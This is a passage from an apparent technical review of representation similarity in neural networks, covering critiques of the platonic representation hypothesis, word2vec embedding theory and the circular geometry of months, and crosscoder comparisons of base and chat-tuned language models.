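Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is positive when two events occur together more often than they would by chance. If each occurs in 10% of scenes and both occur in 5%, they occur together five times as often as they would by chance, and their PMI is $\log5$, or about 1.6. This kind of similarity comes from the data but differs from similarity between raw inputs. For example, a cup and a saucer look different but often appear together.

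A standard contrastive objective has a similar ideal solution. It rewards a network for matching items that form pairs in the training data more often than they would by chance. If models converge on this kind of representation, it may be partly because they share the same kind of objective.

### Recalculating the evidence

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common measures of similarity give higher scores to larger models even when no real similarity exists. One reason is width. Take two unrelated sets of random vectors in $d$ dimensions, which vary equally in all directions, and compare them using $n$ inputs. Their kernel alignment is then roughly

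$$\frac{d}{n+d}.$$

With 1,024 inputs, the baseline is about 0.16 for vectors with 200 dimensions and 0.89 for vectors with 8,192. It is usually lower for real networks because their activity varies much more in some directions than in others, but it still rises with width.

Depth has a similar effect. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two models with 10 layers each allow 100 comparisons, while two with 40 layers each allow 1,600, so the deeper pair is more likely to get a high score by chance.

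Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the inputs of one model, so that each image was compared with the wrong caption, and repeating the whole analysis. The shuffled scores show what chance alone produces. If $\tau$ is a threshold that chance scores rarely exceed, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

A raw score of 0.92 with a threshold of 0.89 thus becomes 0.27.

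They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching text. Before the correction, kernel alignment rose with the language model's capability (correlation 0.86). After the correction, the correlation was 0.45, and they found no systematic increase with model size. Other measures of overall geometry changed in much the same way.

A nearest-neighbour measure gave a different result. It counts how many of the ten inputs closest to each input in one model are also among the ten closest in the other. With 1,024 inputs, the overlap expected by chance is about 1%, whatever the width of the models. The measure's correlation with language-model capability stayed near 0.85 after the correction. As capability increased, the models had more neighbours in common, but the distances between inputs did not become more similar.

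Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on the same neighbourhoods but not the same overall geometry. They found the same pattern between language models and video models, but only when the video models were large enough.

Their correction removes agreement due to chance but doesn't explain the agreement that remains. Shuffling destroys every relation between the two sets of representations, including any that comes from similarities among the inputs. Two vision models that only preserved the raw similarities of their images would easily pass the test.

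*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) states that the link between performance and similarity holds only for the nearest-neighbour measure. It adds that researchers haven't agreed on what the models are supposed to converge to.

Other objections are philosophical. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* argues that a probability distribution over events in the world is not itself a representation, so representations can't converge to it. It rejects the platonic claim in favour of a weaker one about alignment between models' representations. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the "disjunction problem". Suppose a unit responds to cats and also to small dogs seen in poor light. It might represent cats and sometimes make mistakes, or it might represent "cat or small dog in poor light". The correlations fit both descriptions, and finding the same correlations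 in a second network doesn't help us choose between them. The paper suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis may need to take into account how a system uses its representations in a task.

### Why models may agree

Even genuine agreement between models has several possible causes, including shared training data. Many vision models learn from ImageNet or from large collections of captioned web images, which depict many of the same things. In Mahner and colleagues' study, seven CLIP models trained on different web collections had unusually similar universality scores, so the choice of collection made little difference to the scores. But the collections may have contained much the same structure because they all came from the web. Ciernik and colleagues found that training on less diverse images noticeably affected how consistent the models' similarities were.

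Another cause is that objectives overlap. Classifying objects, matching captions and telling photographs apart all reward a network for encoding what an object is. Taskonomy networks trained on two-dimensional tasks had fewer features in common with other models, possibly because their objectives overlapped less. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their collection favours models suited to tasks people find useful, so a more varied set of objectives might show less convergence.

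Their results also conflict with one prediction of the platonic hypothesis. If capability drives convergence, more accurate vision models should have more universal features. But universality had almost no correlation with ImageNet accuracy among 101 models (−0.04) or with model size among all 162 (0.08). The hypothesis could still hold for agreement between vision and language, or for measures that compare whole representations. Ciernik and colleagues found that models with similar accuracy tended to have similar representations on datasets limited to one kind of subject, but that many pairs of accurate models had dissimilar representations on ImageNet.

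Researchers sometimes take agreement with the brain as evidence that models have found the structure of the visual world. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) predicts from this that whatever pushes models towards the shared representation should also improve their match to the brain. Mahner and colleagues found that models with more universal features did better predict both activity in a macaque's visual cortex (a correlation of 0.74) and human judgements of similarity (0.76).

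Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, found that the features most like those in the human brain were the ones shared by networks with different architectures, tasks and training data. This favours natural images over any particular objective as the explanation. But reducing each network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions had little effect on its measured similarity to the brain. A strong match can therefore leave most of a network's features untested.

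The similarity measure may also create much of the apparent agreement. Lampinen and colleagues warn that comparisons between models and brains can be biased towards features that the models represent strongly. As in the earlier example of an easy and a hard feature, two networks can have a kernel alignment close to 1 even if only one has the hard feature. Nearest-neighbour measures can have the same bias, because a feature with a large variance also strongly affects which inputs are close together.

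## Language models, where the text supplies both input and target

In the comparisons of image networks, researchers kept the photographs and changed the task. They can't easily do the same with a language model during pretraining, its first and longest stage, because the text also supplies the targets, and each target becomes part of the next input. Editing the text so that "snow" and "ski" appear together more often changes both which words resemble each other in use and which predictions lower the loss. Either input similarity or the training objective could therefore explain a feature that reflects the statistics of the text.

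Strict input similarity also predicts very little about words. Tokens enter the model as equally distant codes, like the 113 numbers in the modular addition task, and two passages are similar in raw form only if they share some tokens in the same positions. People who say that a language model represents similar words similarly usually mean another kind of similarity.

### Three ways for words to be alike

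Two words can look alike, appear among the same other words, or lead to the same next words. These three kinds of likeness often go together, but not always:

| Pair | Spelling | Context | Continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "desert", "dessert" | Alike | Different | Different |
| "Los", "San" | Different | Alike (California) | Different ("Angeles", "Francisco") |
| "allergic", "according" | Different | Different | Alike ("to") |
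| "sofa", "couch" | Different | Alike | Alike |

Similar spelling is the only kind of similarity between words that is present in the raw input, and the model can detect it directly only when the words share tokens. If "desert" and "dessert" are each a single token, their codes have nothing in common.

Next-token prediction most directly rewards grouping words by what tends to follow them. If "sofa" and "couch" always led to the same predictions, a model could merge them without making its predictions worse. But a model that merged "Los" and "San" would often confuse Los Angeles with San Francisco.

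Similarity of context is harder to assign to either account. Anyone can measure it from the text without training a model, so it looks like input similarity. But it also matters to the training objective, because the topic of a passage helps predict many later words. "Los" and "San" both make words about California more likely in the next few sentences, so it can help a model to represent them similarly in one respect and differently in another.

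### From word counts to geometry

The effect of context is easiest to study in word2vec, an algorithm from 2013 that gives each word a single vector, called its embedding. Training increases the inner product of two embeddings when the words occur near each other and decreases it for words drawn at random. The algorithm ignores word order, so it can learn only from how often each pair of words occurs together.

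Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, worked out which embeddings this produces. They approximated the loss by a simpler function, weighted the word pairs so that common words wouldn't dominate, and gave each word one embedding where word2vec uses two. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that a pair of nearby words consists of words $i$ and $j$, and $P_i$ the frequency of word $i$. Training then amounts to making the inner products of the embeddings match the matrix

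$$M_{ij}=\frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)}.$$

An entry is positive when two words occur together more often than they would by chance, as is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) in the platonic representation hypothesis. The entry and the PMI are close unless they are large.

Suppose a language has only four words, "snow", "ski", "beach" and "surf", and all are equally common. In 112 pairs of nearby words, chance would give each combination 7 pairs. Suppose the actual counts $N$, with the words in that order, are those on the left:

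$$N=\begin{pmatrix}13&9&3&3\\9&13&3&3\\3&3&13&9\\3&3&9&13\end{pmatrix},\qquad M=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.25&-0.8&-0.8\\0.25&0.6&-0.8&-0.8\\-0.8&-0.8&0.6&0.25\\-0.8&-0.8&0.25&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

For "snow" and "ski", for example, the entry in $M$ is $(9-7)/8=0.25$. The embeddings depend on the matrix's eigenvectors, which are patterns across the words that multiplication by the matrix only rescales. The scaling factor is the eigenvalue. Three patterns have positive eigenvalues:

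| Pattern | snow | ski | beach | surf | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter or summer | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2.45 |
| Snow or ski | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Beach or surf | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.35 |

The fourth pattern, in which all the words have the same value, has an eigenvalue of −0.75. This model can't learn it, because a matrix of inner products between embeddings has no negative eigenvalues.

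According to the theory, embeddings with $d$ dimensions learn the $d$ patterns with the largest eigenvalues. From small initial weights, a pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda$ emerges after about $\tfrac1\lambda\ln(\lambda/s_0^2)$ units of time, where $s_0^2$ is its initial squared size. If $s_0^2$ is 0.0001, the seasonal pattern takes about 4 units and the other two about 23. Between those times, "snow" and "ski" have almost the same embedding, and with only one dimension they would stay that way. Saxe and colleagues found the same order of learning in linear networks.

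### How well the theory fits

Karkada and colleagues trained word2vec and their simplified model on 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200-dimensional embeddings. They also calculated embeddings directly from $M$, from PMI, and from PMI with negative values set to zero. The table shows each set's accuracy on analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen", and its score on MEN, a benchmark based on human ratings of how related two words are.

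| Embeddings | Analogies | MEN score |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% | 0.744 |
| Simplified model | 65.1% | 0.755 |
| Calculated from $M$ | 66.3% | 0.755 |
| Calculated from positive PMI | 50.6% | 0.740 |
| Calculated from PMI | 8.4% | 0.448 |

The leading learned directions matched too. In both word2vec and the simplified model, the first three principal components corresponded to biography, government and geography, which are common topics on Wikipedia. Much later components, such as the hundredth, were hard to interpret and did not match.

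All these embeddings come from the same text, so the poor result for PMI shows that the statistics don't determine the features by themselves. With enough dimensions, the PMI matrix would be the ideal solution for word2vec. With only 200, a least-squares fit to PMI uses too much of its capacity on pairs that hardly ever occur together, because their PMI is a very large negative number. The loss therefore affects which statistics fill the available dimensions.

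The loss never directly rewards completing analogies, so the ability to complete them is a by-product. Karkada and colleagues found that the difference between related words, such as "went" and "going", lies mostly along a few of the strongest patterns, while the others add a lot of noise. For "went" and "going", many of the strongest patterns concerned history or change over time.

The theory covers only one embedding per word, and its argument for random initial weights is not yet a full proof. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives a similar account of next-token predictors, in which concepts emerge as principal components of the training data's statistics. These models must account for word order, which $M$ ignores. "Los" and "San" could have nearly the same embedding in word2vec, but a language model has to separate them before it predicts the next word.

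### Why the months form a circle

In the earlier experiments by Prieto and colleagues, a network that reconstructed its input arranged the months in a circle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues derived the same circle from word co-occurrence in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026). They assumed that the strength of association between two months depends only on the interval between them, and found this approximately true on Wikipedia.

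Four seasons are enough to see why a circle follows. Suppose that in the matrix $M$ each season has a value of 0.8 with itself, 0.2 with its neighbours and −0.2 with the opposite season. After we subtract the average embedding, three patterns remain:

| Spring | Summer | Autumn | Winter | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.2 |

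The first two patterns are equally strong and place the seasons around a circle in calendar order. The third pattern raises spring and autumn and lowers summer and winter, bending the circle into a saddle. Researchers had already seen this shape in language models and compared it to a Pringle.

With twelve months, the patterns are waves that repeat once a year, twice a year and so on. If the association between months fades exponentially with the interval, the variance of the $n$th wave is roughly proportional to

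$$\frac{1}{1+\sigma^2\pi^2n^2},$$

where $\sigma$ measures how slowly it fades, in half-years. At $\sigma=1$, the yearly wave has about 3.7 times the variance of the half-yearly one, so a plot of the two main components shows a circle.

Historical years don't wrap around, so they form an open curve. In embeddings trained on Wikipedia, this curve has kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia covers them so heavily that the symmetry partly breaks down. For American states, the strongest patterns vary slowly across the map. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to other symmetries and uses it to explain a spherical arrangement of celestial objects in language models.

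The theory also explains why a linear probe can read dates and coordinates from embeddings. A weighted sum of slow and fast waves can approximate a straight line, and therefore a date or a latitude. As the number of components $r$ increases, the squared error falls roughly as $1/r$ for a timeline and $1/\sqrt r$ for a map. A decodable map is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to reason about geography, since the map can arise from which place names appear together in text.

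### Removing the months from each other's company

Karkada and colleagues (2026) then tested whether the circle needs direct co-occurrence between months. In the statistics for 25,000 words, they set every pair of months to exactly the chance level. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still arranged the months in a circle, in the right order. (They left out "May" when calculating the circle because it is also a verb.)

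The circle survived because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite, so the months' associations with these words still reflect the order of the calendar. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) discusses a similar result for analogies, which persist even when word pairs such as "king" and "queen" no longer occur together.

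This result depends on the embeddings having few dimensions. Embeddings with as many dimensions as words could reproduce the altered entries and lose the circle. With far fewer dimensions, they mostly retain patterns shared by many words, and changing 144 entries out of 625 million hardly affects those patterns. Limiting the dimensions can therefore make a feature more robust, although it also causes networks to drop rare features.

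### How far this extends to large models

Karkada and colleagues compared these predictions with the internal activity of the language model Gemma 2 2B. Its representations of months formed a circle and its representations of years an open curve, as predicted. The main patterns in the representations of states also resembled the predicted ones, both in Gemma and in EmbeddingGemma, a smaller model that turns whole texts into vectors.

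This is good evidence that the theory describes some of the geometry in larger models, but weaker evidence about what causes that geometry. The researchers altered the statistics only for word embeddings and didn't retrain Gemma on altered text. Gemma might also learn to arrange months in a circle for a reason that doesn't apply to word2vec. A circle helps in working out which month comes five months after November, just as it did for modular addition, and text contains many such calculations.

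The raw input also clearly affected Gemma's representations. The model reads a year one digit at a time, and years with the same last digit or last two digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, had similar representations. In the representations of the states, the strongest pattern separated names with two tokens, such as "New York", from the others. The input-similarity account predicts this pattern, but Karkada and colleagues omitted it from their comparison because it reflects how the model divides up text, not what the names mean.

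When Gemma received only the name of a month, "May" stayed out of place in every layer, but when the prompt made clear that the word was a month, "May" moved closer to its place on the circle from layer to layer. A theory with one fixed vector per word can't explain this effect of context. The training objective probably can, because different text follows "May" the month and "may" the verb.

Karkada and colleagues suggest that the geometry follows principles that depend on neither the task nor the architecture. Their results support this for architecture, but the tasks were not very different, since word2vec and next-token prediction both reward a model for learning which words occur together. A test of whether the features depend on the objective would need to change it more drastically.

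### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

After pretraining, developers fine-tune the "base" model on example conversations, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and training reinforces those that score well. Distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, for instance, is much more useful for acting as an assistant than for continuing web pages. If the objective determines the features, this training should create or strengthen features for such distinctions.

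Separate sparse autoencoders for the two models would be hard to compare, because dictionaries can differ even when they come from the same layer of the same model. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, therefore trained one dictionary on both models at once. Such a dictionary is called a crosscoder. It reads the activity of both models on the same text, calculates a single list of latents $f_j$, and reconstructs each model's activity with its own directions:

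$$\hat h^{\text{base}}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{base}}+b^{\text{base}},\qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{chat}}+b^{\text{chat}}.$$

The loss adds the two reconstruction errors to a penalty proportional to

$$\sum_j f_j\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right).$$

A latent is shared if its direction has a substantial length in both models, and it seems to exist only in the fine-tuned model if that length is close to zero in the base model.

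Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Between 4,000 and 5,000 latents were specific to each model, which is 0.4–0.5% of the dictionary. Nearly all the shared latents pointed in similar directions in both models, but for a few thousand, the two directions were weakly or negatively correlated. They suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these old concepts in new ways, but they didn't investigate further. They describe the results as very preliminary and say that most of the model-specific latents were not immediately interpretable.

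### Why the early counts were too high

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found two ways the penalty can make a shared feature look new.

The first is complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature has length 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. If the loss is the squared error plus 0.6 times the length, the crosscoder minimizes it by reducing each length by 0.3, or to zero if the result would be negative. The lengths become 0.7 and 0, so the feature looks exclusive to the chat model, although fine-tuning only made it stronger.

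The second is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents one shared feature with separate latents for the two models. If both directions have length 1, a shared latent adds $2f$ to the penalty and two separate latents add $f+f$, so using a shared latent does not lower the penalty. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly model-specific latents that pointed in exactly the same direction.

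To detect both problems, they measured how well each "chat-only" latent could explain the base model's activity compared with the chat model's. They applied this test to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The original kind of crosscoder classified 3,176 of its 73,728 latents (4.3%) as chat-only, but most failed the test.

Minder and colleagues then replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active on average. Splitting a shared feature now takes up two of those places, so training discourages it. This version produced fewer latents classified as chat-only, but most of them passed. Among the 3,176 most chat-specific latents from each crosscoder, BatchTopK also had more genuine ones. The original method therefore overcounted new features and missed some real ones.

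They didn't test Claude, so we can't say how far the 0.4–0.5% should fall. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 4.3%, because the models, training data and dictionary sizes all differed. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that latents exclusive to one model tend to be active more often and to respond to several unrelated things, so the number of these latents is not necessarily the number of concepts.

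### A small share of features with a large effect

A few new features can account for much of the change in behaviour. Minder and colleagues took the base model's activity, added the contributions of selected latents, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They used KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, to measure how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's own.

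Adding the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 BatchTopK latents (about 2% of the dictionary) reduced the divergence near the start of a reply by 50%, while adding the less specific half reduced it by only 6%. Adding every latent reduced it by 78% near the start and by 59% over whole replies. But over whole replies, adding only the activity that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct reduced the divergence slightly more than adding every latent did, so the dictionary misses much of what fine-tuning changed.

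Some of the chat-specific latents responded to harmful requests, false statements by the user, or the requested length of an answer. One responded strongly to questions about the model's own experiences. Its activation was 57.1 when a user asked when the model had been scared, and 15.7 when the user asked when people are scared. The objective-based account would predict latents like these, because these distinctions matter for the new objective.

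However, fine-tuning had also changed the input. Chat models read conversations with special markers that separate the user's messages from the replies, and about 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on these markers. Copying the chat model's activity at the markers alone worked as well as, or slightly better than, adding the more specific half of the latents. Some of the new features may therefore result from the new text format. Fine-tuning a model on the same conversations with different target replies would help separate the effects of input and target.

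### New features or new uses

Most earlier studies suggest that fine-tuning mainly changes how a model uses the features it already has. Minder and colleagues cite work showing that fine-tuning changed the weight given to existing components, strengthened existing circuits, and affected the upper layers more than the lower ones. Lindsey and colleagues cite a study by Kissane and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders trained on a base model largely worked on the fine-tuned model too. But Minder and colleagues say conclusive evidence is still lacking.

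Their crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active on different inputs, because it computes a single activation for each latent from both models together. The latent for questions about the model's experiences could be either, since a base model has presumably already learned about fear and about questions addressed to "you".

Other methods follow features through training. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues) starts with a dictionary for the base model and fine-tunes it along with the model to see how each feature changes. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) and *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) apply crosscoders to snapshots from pretraining. Snapshots could also provide a control. Features change during pretraining even though the objective stays the same, so researchers could check how many latents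 appear new after the same amount of extra pretraining.

Fine-tuning could create few features even if the objective strongly influences which features a model learns. Fine-tuning usually involves far less computation than pretraining, and fine-tuned models' weights often stay close to those of their base models, so new features have less opportunity to form. Pretraining also teaches a model to predict almost every kind of writing, including arguments, apologies and refusals, so many of the distinctions an assistant needs were already relevant to the pretraining task.

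There is much less evidence about reinforcement learning. Minder and colleagues also examined models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning for reasoning and medical knowledge, and BatchTopK again gave cleaner results than the original penalty. This supports the method but doesn't show whether reinforcement learning creates features or redirects existing ones. The effects of the objective and the inputs are also harder to separate than in ordinary fine-tuning, because the model trains on text it has written itself, so rewards that change what it writes also change its inputs.
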